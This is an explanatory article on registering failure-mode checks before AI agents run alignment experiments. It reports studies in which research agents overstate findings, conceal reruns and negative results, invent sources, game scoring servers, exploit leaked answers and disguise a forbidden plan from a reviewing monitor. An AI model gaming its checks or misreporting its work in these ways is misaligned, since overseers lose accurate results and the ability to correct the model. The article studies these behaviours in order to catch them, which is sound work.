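# Holding automated alignment research agents to preregistered failure-mode checks

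## What it means to register failure checks before an experiment

A preregistered failure-mode check is a test for one particular way an experiment's results could mislead. Before there are any results, the researcher writes down the test and commits to what will happen to the claim if the results fail it. The practice is relevant to AI alignment, the work of making AI models behave as their developers intend, because AI agents now run alignment experiments from start to finish and write up the results themselves.

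In an invented but ordinary case, an agent is assigned to make a small language model more honest. It trains the model, asks it 200 questions that create some pressure to lie, and reports that the honesty score rose from 55% to 75%. The scoring script defines that score as the share of answers that are not lies. Before training, the model gave 80 honest answers, 90 lies and 30 answers the script could not parse. After training, it gave 78 honest answers, 50 lies and 72 answers the script could not parse. The score rose even though the model gave two fewer honest answers, because training damaged its ability to answer. About 40 lies became unreadable answers, which the script counted towards the honesty score.

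Published work shows how this mistake could happen. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test honesty by asking a model neutrally what it believes, then asking again under pressure. They count conflicting answers as lies, mark evasive answers separately, and define the score as one minus the share of lies. This is defensible, since declining to answer is not lying, but it greatly affects the score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of their examples, so it scored 73.4%, yet no model in their main comparison was explicitly honest on more than 46%. At least 27 points of Claude's score therefore came from cases where it evaded, refused or had no consistent belief.

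*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) describes a multiple-choice benchmark about images in which a model was asked whether an industrial part was defective and replied "The object is a nail." The benchmark's code marked this as correct because it picks the option closest in spelling, however distant. Changing only the rule for answers that match no option moved accuracy by up to 22 points on identical outputs, but did not change it for models that answered with a clean letter. Graders can also wrongly penalize a model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that models trained on single-letter tasks answered safety questions with single characters, and that an automated safety judge called many of those replies unsafe.

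### From task to report

An alignment research agent is an AI system that proposes, codes, runs and writes up experiments of this kind. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes one set-up. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel on one failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent starts from a briefing that names the failure, the benchmarks and the target model's current scores. It reads a shared literature survey and a leaderboard, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up the one it prefers. Once a monitoring model has approved the code, the agent trains the target for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scores the trained model, and the result goes onto a forum that all five agents read. The agent then starts a fresh session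 with a memory file of what it has tried, and repeats the cycle for up to 48 hours.

The harness is the software that makes this possible. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for one: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; tools for acting on something outside itself; management of what enters and leaves the model's working context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Preregistration relies on the last condition. In the set-up of Chen and colleagues, the evaluator does not score any method whose code lacks approval, and editing the code cancels the approval. This rule is a gate, meaning a rule that stops work or withholds a claim until some condition is met.

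The word "harness" also has a second use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness from the evaluation harness, which runs the test tasks and computes the scores. The faulty script in the honesty case belongs to the evaluation harness. The same guide uses a flight booking to show why an agent's own report is not enough. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the evaluation should check whether the database holds a reservation. For an experiment, the equivalent of the database is the artifacts, meaning the code, logs, data files and trained models that a run leaves behind.

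A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The same method trained with another seed gets a somewhat different score, so an agent that reruns a method until it gets a good score can report luck as progress. Held-out data is kept from the agent during development and used to test the final method. Chen and colleagues use the operating system to block the agents' access to their held-out data and do not mention the data in the briefing.

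### Why alignment work measures proxies

In the honesty case the agent was measuring a proxy for honesty, a stand-in that yields a number. Most sciences use proxies, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment has a particular difficulty with them. Researchers who want to improve a model's mathematics can give it mathematics problems, but they cannot safely give an advanced model the chance to take a harmful action and watch whether it does. They therefore measure honesty on test questions, study small models with a deliberately planted flaw, or look for signals in a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how well the result reflects the real property, without a known correct answer to check that judgement against.

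How much of that judgement falls to the agent depends on the type of work. In *Three types of automated alignment work* (November 2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes empirical research (designing and running experiments, given some idea of the goal), conceptual research (working out what the goal is and how to measure it) and direct alignment work (making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data). He counts designing benchmarks and metrics as conceptual research, although in current practice it is mixed in with the experiments and is often their hardest part. He expects empirical research to be the easiest of the three to automate because it needs mostly the same skills as ordinary AI research.

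Failure checks suit empirical research best because it produces numbers that can fail a check. But the honesty experiment was empirical and still failed on a conceptual question, which was what one can infer about honesty from an unreadable answer. Anyone writing a check for that experiment has to do a little conceptual research first.

### The five parts

A complete check specifies a failure, a test for it, the result expected if the failure is present, a threshold, and a consequence for the claim. The entry for the honesty experiment might read as follows.

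| Part | Entry written before training |
|---|---|
| Named failure | Training makes more answers unreadable, and the scorer credits them as honest |
| Test | Count honest, lying and unreadable answers separately, before and after training, on the stored outputs |
| Result expected if the failure is present | Lies fall, unreadable answers rise by about as much, honest answers stay flat |
| Threshold | The check fails if the share of honest answers rises by less than half the rise in the headline score |
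| Consequence | The agent may not claim greater honesty; it reports the three counts instead |

The headline score rose by 20 points, so the share of honest answers had to rise by at least half that, or 10 points. Instead it fell from 40% to 39%. The check fails and the agent has to drop the claim, though it can still report that the model lies less often and answers less often. The threshold of one half is a judgement, and a stricter researcher might pick another, but it is important to pick it before seeing a gain that the researcher might want to defend.

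The test keeps three separate counts because no single rule for unreadable answers is safe. Hasan and Lwowski had people read 110 answers that had broken the required format. The models had committed to an option in only 23% of them, yet the closest-spelling rule scored 72% as correct. Marking them all wrong gave too low a score, because 17% did state the right answer in words. Another common rule is to leave unreadable answers out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a study of hidden bad behaviour in trained models, drops answers that a judge model rates below a set level of coherence, and it states the rule openly. Even when stated openly, that rule would mislead in the honesty case, where the score would rise from 47% (80 honest answers out of 170 readable ones) to 61% (78 out of 128) although the model had become no more honest. Hasan and Lwowski recommend that benchmarks publish the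 rate of unreadable answers along with the score under at least two rules, and a registered check can include the same requirement.

Registering failure checks before an experiment is a form of preregistration, which *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) defines as publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before collecting data. Vaccaro's template for studies of AI behaviour requires researchers to decide in advance how to handle malformed or refused responses. Researchers can exclude these responses, retry them or count them as a category, and the choice can change the result.

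An even closer precedent is Registered Reports, a publishing format in which reviewers assess a study's plan before the data exist. PCI Registered Reports, which runs such reviews, requires reviewers to consider whether a plan has enough "outcome-neutral conditions". These are quality checks, such as a positive control (a case with a known effect that a working experiment must detect) or a check that scores are not all bunched at the top or bottom of the scale. The Cambridge University Press journal PLS similarly asks, in its *Registered Report Guidelines*, for a full description of any such criteria that a study must meet for its test to succeed. Outcome-neutral conditions establish that an experiment could have answered its question either way, whereas a failure-mode check tests for one specific false answer, usually the one the experimenter would like.

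Chen and colleagues already have their agents do part of this. Before training, each agent writes a short paper on its method, and the harness freezes the paper before any result exists so that nobody can change it afterwards. The paper covers the motivation, related work, training objective, data, settings and declarations of compliance with the rules, but not how the result might mislead.

### Four things that look similar

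A unit test is a small program that confirms that a piece of code does what its programmer intended. The honesty script would have passed one, because it flagged contradictions and let everything else through, as intended. The grader that accepted the nail was also running as written. A failure-mode check instead tests whether a claim holds, although a unit test can serve as the test inside one.

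A registered hypothesis might say that training will raise the honesty score by at least ten points. The experiment would have comfortably confirmed it. Registering the scoring rule as well would not have helped if the rule counted unreadable answers as honest, because registering a rule doesn't correct it. The hypothesis describes what the researcher should see if the method works, so someone also has to write down what they would see if the score rose even though the method had failed.

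Held-out evaluation protects against a method that fits only the development data, but not against a bad scoring rule if the same scorer grades the held-out questions, because it will also count gibberish answers to those questions as honest. Sometimes the held-out test has its own grader, as with the test for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) in the work of Chen and colleagues, and then it may catch the fault by luck. Vaccaro points out that behavioural experiments on AI agents often have nothing to hold out, since the experiment is itself the evaluation.

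A good reviewer might well ask about unreadable answers once the results are in, but by then the reviewer has seen the 20-point gain and can decide that a rise from 30 unreadable answers to 72 is tolerable. Reviewers also tend to look where they already expect trouble. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact writes in *automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), a post about its own agents' logs, that a researcher with a view of how a run went will probably ask an AI to search the logs for what that view predicts. In one of the team's runs, the researcher thought all had gone well, and only a closer look showed that an agent had submitted more than ten near-identical entries in a row to profit from noise in the score.

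### Registering a conclusion is something else

The same team also tried fixing the conclusion in advance. It told its agents to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, and a language model scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. The agents had found that the scores were noisy and were resubmitting the same text to get a high score by chance. The team suggests that preregistering the conclusion may have encouraged this, because the agents could have inferred from the slanted brief that misrepresentation was acceptable.

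That is a guess, as the team says, and it can hardly be the whole explanation, because the agent with the near-identical entries was relying on chance in the same way in a run where nobody had dictated a conclusion. Whatever the cause, it is still worth distinguishing between registering a conclusion and registering checks. An agent with a registered conclusion has a position to defend, so every result that contradicts it is an obstacle. If only the checks are registered, the agent can complete its task properly by reporting that its method failed.

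### Error, reward hacking and sabotage

The honesty case could have come about in three ways. It may have been honest error, in which the agent picked up the script and never noticed how it treated gibberish. It may have been reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In that case, the agent noticed that gibberish scored well and trained the model to produce it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, gives the example of an AI that bypasses the tests on its code. Or it may have been sabotage, in which the agent had a hidden aim, such as getting an unsafe model accepted as safe, and produced a result it knew to be false. Bowkis and colleagues deliberately set sabotage aside and argue that undetected errors alone could leave developers confident in a misaligned model.

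Registered checks mainly address honest error and reward hacking. Counting the answers again gives 39% whether or not the agent knew about the flaw, so nobody needs to establish what it intended. This matters because, as Carlsmith notes, we often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do honest work, but may lack it for an AI. The practice is much weaker against a saboteur, because an agent that writes its own checks can leave out the failure it plans to exploit or set thresholds it knows it will clear. Reward hacking can also come to resemble sabotage. Chen and colleagues caught a few agents disguising a forbidden training plan from the model that reviewed it, apparently to get a better score.

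Even with a well-meaning agent, a check only covers a failure that somebody thought to name. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make mistakes that do not resemble human ones. In their example, an agent builds a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and saves it as "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read it. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, and for the same reason unlikely to list it as something to check.

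## How AI research agents come to report results they do not have

A spurious success, such as the 20-point rise in the honesty score, is a reported positive result that the experiment does not support, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. An agent may claim something its own files contradict, run a test that could only give a positive result, or measure something easier than what it was asked to measure. Some agents leave bad results out of the write-up, and a few make up evidence.

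Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, counted failures of all these kinds in a collection of runs called AutoResearchEval. They turned 100 published papers from seven scientific domains into tasks. Each task describes what scientists knew before the paper and what still puzzled them, but withholds the paper's findings. Seventy tasks are open-ended, with no score to measure the agent's progress, and the other thirty have a score to improve. The agent plans, searches the literature, runs experiments, analyses them, writes a report and reviews it without human help. Eight combinations of harness and model each attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs of about 92 steps each. The tasks come from science at large, so the results describe AI research agents in general and not agents doing alignment work.

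Human experts read complete runs, including the code and logs, and sorted the failures they saw into 45 patterns. An AI judge then looked for those patterns in all 800 runs and found about 16 per run. Engineering trouble such as crashes and numerical errors made up only 7.9% of the total, and the patterns behind spurious success were far more common.

| How the report goes wrong | Patterns, with the share of runs that showed them |
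|---|---|
| The agent's files contradict or fail to support the claim | Conclusion does not follow from the method (77.5%); code differs from the method described (72.1%); claim matches no code or log (60.5%) |
| The test is invalid | Validation could not fail (69.0%); experiment does not test the hypothesis (52.5%); disproof condition is out of reach (44.6%) |
| The agent substitutes another measure | Metric does not reflect the objective (68.1%) |
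| The agent buries negative results | Findings overstated and negative results concealed (78.1%); contrary evidence left unaddressed (60.8%) |
| The agent invents evidence | Made-up or untraceable sources (13% to 61%, depending on the system); made-up results (3% to 36%) |

In the most common pattern, which can occur alongside any of these, the agent finds a severe flaw during its self-review and then delivers the report without fixing it. This happened in 660 runs (82.5%).

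In one energy-forecasting run, an agent had to find out whether a small, interpretable model could beat a deep neural network at predicting heating and cooling demand. It downloaded real data, split it correctly by date, and reported that the small model's error was 22.4% lower than the network's. But the network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variance in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% is typical. In its self-review, the agent wrote that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a trivial baseline, but it did neither, and its abstract opens with the 22.4% figure. It would have been easy to register a check in advance that rejects the comparison unless the network explains at least 60% of the variance.

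The reliability of the 82.5% figure depends on the AI judge. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.75 for individual patterns and 0.83 for the four broad causes that group them. The experts themselves reached only 0.85 with one another, after five rounds of refining the definitions, so the judge did fairly well overall. But Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for each pattern, and they treat the group that includes the uncorrected flaw as less certain than the rest. There is also reason to expect a high count for that flaw, because every agent had to review its own report and a model asked for criticism will usually supply some. The count therefore depends heavily on which flaws the judge considered severe. The agents also worked under fixed limits of time and tokens,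 and some may have run short before they could repair anything. For these reasons, the exact figure is weaker evidence than cases like the energy forecast, which anyone can check.

### Claims that the files contradict

The evidence against a claim was often already in the agent's own run directory. One agent simulated zinc levels in cancer cells and reported increases of 640-fold and 1,300-fold over normal cells. Its report cites a normal range of 10 to 100 picomolar, but the agent never compared that range with the level in its simulated normal cell, which was 0.46 picomolar. That baseline was at least 20 times too low, which inflated every increase by the same factor. With a baseline inside the cited range, the increases would have been roughly 6-fold to 60-fold.

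Fei and colleagues doubt that stronger models will fix this problem, because the agents are already able to compare a report with its own files. Unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems, but invented evidence was much rarer in the strongest ones. The judge found made-up results in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max. An agent's logs can reveal invented evidence. One agent cited a Volkswagen web page as the primary source for a set of sustainability ratings, but its log shows that it never opened that page and only tried similar addresses, which failed to load.

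The same authors conclude that the fault lies in the models, not the harnesses. Their design can't really separate the two, since six of the eight systems ran in the same harness, Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one. None of the eight systems had an outside check on its method, and the study did not test adding one. A harness that forced the comparison might therefore remove many of these claims.

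People outside the project often can't make the comparison themselves. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Research Agents* that 83% of the 24 research systems they examined had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### Tests that could not fail

When a validation cannot fail, the agent has usually tested an idea on data it made itself. One agent, asked to judge which of several health indices best predicts heart disease over time, simulated the patients. Its formula for generating the disease favoured one index, and that index won by a margin smaller than the noise. The simulated patients also had no follow-up times, so the data could not show which index best predicts disease over time.

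An agent can state what would disprove its hypothesis and still report a result it does not have. One agent set out to show that research combining three technologies was an emerging field rather than an established one. It said the hypothesis would be wrong only if more than half of the papers already combined all three and had a mature common core. It found a share of about 0.67%, but its search terms were so narrow that the share could never have come near half. Anyone who checked only whether the agent had stated a condition would have been satisfied. If the agent had preregistered this threshold, it could have truthfully reported that its claim survived.

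Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, followed four machine learning projects closely enough to see how invalid tests come about. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the stages from idea to paper outline, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. Three of the projects failed:

- In a project on world models (learned simulators that an AI system uses for planning), the coding agent rebuilt an existing method as a baseline and accidentally fed it zeros in place of rewards. The baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, so beating it would have meant nothing.
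- A second project on world models used a game so easy that the new method and the baseline both avoided almost every disaster, which left no difference to find. The agent also ran only one seed.
- A project on cooperation between unfamiliar partners never got beyond simplified code. The coding agent described its own output as a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton", meaning a bare minimum version.

The agent assigned to evaluate results recognised that both world-model experiments were invalid. It did worse on the fourth project, which tested a way of detecting jailbreaks. The experiment produced degenerate outputs that nobody flagged until a person stepped in, and the first automated draft stressed the positive findings and played down the limitations. After human editing, the paper was good enough for Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

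Trehan and Chopra partly blame the agents' habit of judging an experiment by the summary files written during it rather than by the raw logs. They list declaring success despite obvious failure as one of six recurring problems. The other five are falling back on habits from training data (such as using outdated software libraries), simplifying the method when the code gets difficult, losing track of earlier decisions, lacking practical knowledge of the field, and designing poor experiments. Four projects with 2025 models cannot show how common these problems are. Still, the baseline that received no rewards and the untrained network in the energy forecast are essentially the same mistake, and a newer agent made the second one in a different field.

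### Measures that replace the question

An agent can also run a sound analysis of the wrong quantity. Claude Sonnet 5 was supposed to report a prediction error, but it reported a gap of 24 percentage points in digital technology adoption between smaller and larger firms. It ran the analysis competently and corrected one of its own assumptions about sample sizes, but no adoption gap could have answered the question.

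Giving the agent an official score does not solve the problem. In one of the tasks with a target, the agent had to learn from examples how to solve a family of equations, and a program scored its accuracy on unseen inputs. The task description happened to include the exact solution to one of the equations. The agent submitted that formula without training a model or reading the training data, and its error was close to zero. Another agent had to search for a good error-correction scheme for quantum computers. It submitted a program that contained a real search but by default skipped it and returned a stored answer. The agent described this in a code comment, so a reader could have caught it, but the scoring program could not.

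A bad method can also score well if it happens to reach the right answer. On a question about trade, Sonnet 5 found the paper behind its task and called the paper's design replicable. It then used a different measure and a different test, reached a conclusion in the right direction, and got full marks.

*Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports related faults in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. In controlled tests, the systems chose easier benchmarks over more representative ones and used test data during training.

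### Write-ups compared with results

Two tests from 2026 gave agents much larger budgets, and the agents' write-ups were very different. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training technique (a way of improving a language model after its initial training) that beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. Neither agent had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced that method.

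On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its technique slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol copied. Fable's technique brought no improvement.

The write-ups made the agents' results look much better than they were. When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, and the transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's left them out. Both agents described their new mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were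 not directly untrue, but a reader would still have believed that the agents had succeeded.

Newer models did not report more openly. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method but did not mention that method in its write-up.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, saw much more candid behaviour. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect a change in the kind of data reaching a model for tables. For each question the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time. The researchers who wrote the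 original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, in what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation. The agent's personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and its tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred approaches, but their objections were specific enough for others to check.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them as the evidence went against them. Subagents, to which the main agent delegates work, misreported results five times. The main agent had been instructed to double-check their work, and it caught all five misreports before the final draft.

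The agents were candid, but their conclusions were still unsound. In the tables project, the agent tried a few signals taken from the model's internal workings, saw them fail, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Although the claim was negative, it went beyond what the test supported, as a spurious success does. The agent's final self-review made nearly the same objection, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show there was nothing to find. The self-reviews never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a better design.

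The models alone do not explain the difference in candour, because the same models were candid in some studies and not in others. Opus 4.8 was candid in the shadow evaluations, but overstated findings with concealed negative results were among the ten most frequent patterns for every system in AutoResearchEval, including the one that ran Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol hid its reruns from Epoch AI, but when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with Sol, it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding.

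Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. Epoch AI gave its agents a score to beat, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to satisfy reviewers, who could in principle accept a negative result. But most AutoResearchEval tasks had no score either, so this can't be the full explanation. The studies also looked for different things. Kirgis and colleagues searched for deception that would win a high rating for an unsupported result, while the AutoResearchEval judge also counted ordinary overclaiming. With three shadow-evaluation papers and a handful of Epoch AI runs, the safest conclusion is that candour in one setting is poor evidence of candour in another.

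### Flaws the agent saw and flaws it never imagined

Outside rules don't require a more capable agent, and they can act on flaws that the agent has written down. Fei and colleagues point out that if an agent calls its own result uninterpretable, the harness can refuse the report until the result or the claim changes. This would have stopped the energy forecast. Another rule could have required Fable and Sol to disclose every training run, since the reruns were in their logs. Rules can also cover contradictions that the agent never noticed, such as the two zinc levels, if a person or program must compare the report with the files.

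A rule of this kind cannot help when the possibility appears nowhere in the run. One agent studying how batteries age found the paper with the diagnostic method its task called for, but then committed to a different model and a question of its own. When the results refuted its hypothesis, it reinterpreted them within the same framework. In its self-review, it criticised a secondary parameter but did not consider whether it had answered the right question.

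The judge found an ignored flaw in 660 of the 800 runs and, in 502, a fatal error that the agent's final review had missed, so at least 362 runs had both. Even if the agents in those runs had fixed every flaw they noticed, their reports would still have contained a fatal error.

The agents in these studies mostly diagnosed their problems after seeing the bad numbers, which is too late for a preregistered check. Trehan and Chopra's projects give a small indication of how well agents foresee problems, since one of their agents listed potential pitfalls for each idea before any code existed.

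Some of those entries were good. For the world-model project that ended with the easy game, the agent warned of heavy computation, and the planned method was indeed too slow to train. For the project with the broken baseline, it listed the extra model's overhead, blind spots and unstable training, but did not foresee that the baseline might receive no rewards.

It is harder to say whether the agent's list anticipated the failure in the jailbreak project. The detector treated inconsistent answers as a sign of an attack, on the theory that a conflict between refusing and complying would make a model's answers vary. It missed 85% to 98% of harmful prompts, mainly because well-aligned models refuse in the same stock phrases every time, and the detector classified prompts with consistent answers as safe. The nearest entry on the agent's list was about attackers who learn to force consistent harmful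 answers. The agent had anticipated that consistent answers could defeat the detector, but not that they could come from routine refusals.

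## False success in alignment experiments run by agents

Researchers at Anthropic have twice put teams of agents to work on alignment problems with a numerical score, and a team at Arcadia Impact has done the same on a smaller scale. The agents usually raised the score, but it was harder to tell how much of each rise was real.

The first Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), set up a small version of a problem that may arise once AI models outperform the people training them. The people's feedback will contain mistakes, and the model should learn what they meant without copying the mistakes. In the study, a small model (the weak teacher) labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model (the strong student) learns from the labels. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better.

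The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It measures how far the student gets from the teacher's accuracy towards the ceiling, which is the accuracy the student would reach with correct labels:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A student that does no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

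Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. They did best when each started with a vague direction and had no fixed workflow.

The 0.97 is partly a product of the search. The agents never saw the correct answers to the test questions, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. The winning method was therefore the one that happened to suit those questions best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. The two humans also reported their best result, but they almost certainly chose it from far fewer attempts.

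Data that played no part in the search gives a fairer test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applied two methods from the chat task to judging mathematics answers and computer programs, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied on the untrained student's own guesses, which were much poorer on code.

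The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The 0.5-point improvement was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial did not test the method behind the 0.97. They suspect their own implementation was at fault, because they used only the simplest way of reading the large model's preferences. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the agents' methods, but it does show that a developer can learn little about a large model from a score on two small ones.

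### Shortcuts that passed a harder test

Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. On code, agents grouped programs by the AI model that had probably written them and learned which groups tended to be correct. Others ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also attacked the scoring itself by training with many seeds and keeping the luckiest result, and some used the server's scores to infer hidden answers.

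None of the authors had predicted these hacks, although they had worked hard to make the data difficult to exploit, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. When they patched the environment, the agents found other hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, but it could only have disqualified the ones it noticed.

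Each task also had an out-of-distribution test, whose questions differed systematically from the training data. Researchers use such tests because a method that relies on quirks of its training data should fail them. But Wen and colleagues report that on mathematics and code, high-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the data passed. This is probably because the new questions were harder but came with the same kind of candidate answers. The code questions, for instance, came from the more difficult levels of the same collection. If the most common answer is usually right on easy problems, it may well be right on harder ones too.

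These shortcuts would have passed a natural check to register, that the method must also work on out-of-distribution data. A better check might scramble the teacher's labels and train the student again. Any method that still scored well could not be learning from the teacher, so nobody would have to foresee the particular shortcut. But this check would also flag some legitimate methods. Wen and colleagues allowed agents to draw out the student's existing knowledge, and a method that does this well may hardly need the teacher.

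### Ten failures, with separate tests

In the next study, Chen and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the first, could learn from these hacks. They had their agents submit trained models instead of predictions and never showed the agents the test questions. An agent therefore could not infer an answer by varying individual predictions.

They studied ten alignment failures and, for most of them, gave the agents three to five benchmarks or parts of benchmarks to improve. For each benchmark, they calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. In the example at the start, raising the honesty score from 55% to 75% would have closed 44% of the gap. An agent's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven progress. Shares of 80%, 80% and 10% give an overall score of 40%, and the overall score is zero if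 one benchmark doesn't improve.

| Failure | Gap closed by the best method | What the held-out benchmark tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
| Deception | 82% | New situations that give a reason to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | A model acting as an agent with tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks with a different grader |
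| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A regulation left out of the scored questions |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pressure from a user with a false belief |

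On all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a fresh test for the chosen method. They applied the method to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. They also ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations meant to bring out the bad behaviour and talks to the target model. A judge model then grades the target's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

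This is the strongest case so far that agents can do sound work on alignment problems that researchers know how to measure. The audit shared no scenarios or format with the benchmarks, and nobody used it to pick the methods in these runs. A shortcut would have had to work in several quite different settings to go undetected.

Broad measurement seems to be essential. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% on one benchmark the team had not seen and −12% on another. They repeated the experiment with three teams on jailbreaks. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero.

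The comparison with humans is less persuasive. The researchers recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the failures, and gave them up to eight hours to propose a training method. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven failures for which the humans proposed ideas, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the humans 20%. But the agents' figure comes from the best of roughly 150 methods per run, while the humans' figure is for their average proposal. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. The humans also could not see a score and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

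### What the checks stopped and what they let through

A method could also raise its safety score by damaging the model. Chen and colleagues therefore tested general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and disqualified any method that scored clearly below the untrained model. According to their appendix, this check could miss substantial damage because, with 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to disqualify a method. Instruction-following fell in all ten reported models, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

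None of the ten drops in capability was large enough to be statistically convincing alone, but together they are. If the changes were only noise, all ten would be negative about one time in a thousand, or somewhat more often because some of the models share a baseline measurement. Anthropic's summary nevertheless says that the agents' fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The revised version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), says that the methods "largely" preserve capability, and its title no longer includes the word "reliably". The original claim was a mild case of spurious success, made by humans about a gate they had designed themselves.

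A gate in a separate experiment worked much better. Twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers expected that refusing more requests would be the easiest way to look safer, so before the run they added a rule rejecting any model that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the untrained model. The best model that passed scored 21.6, and the best one the rule rejected scored 48.0. Refusals contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

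This rule works as a failure-mode check, though it isn't called one. Without it, the researchers could have reported a score more than twice as high for a less useful model.

The winner only just passed. The lower end of the margin of error on its refusal score was exactly at the limit. A second run with a larger model produced a winner that cleared its limit by 0.001. Several of the drops in instruction-following were also just too small for the gate to catch. If agents search through hundreds of methods for the highest score that a gate will allow, the winner is likely to be close to the limit. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore ask whether they would accept a result exactly at the threshold, because they may get one.

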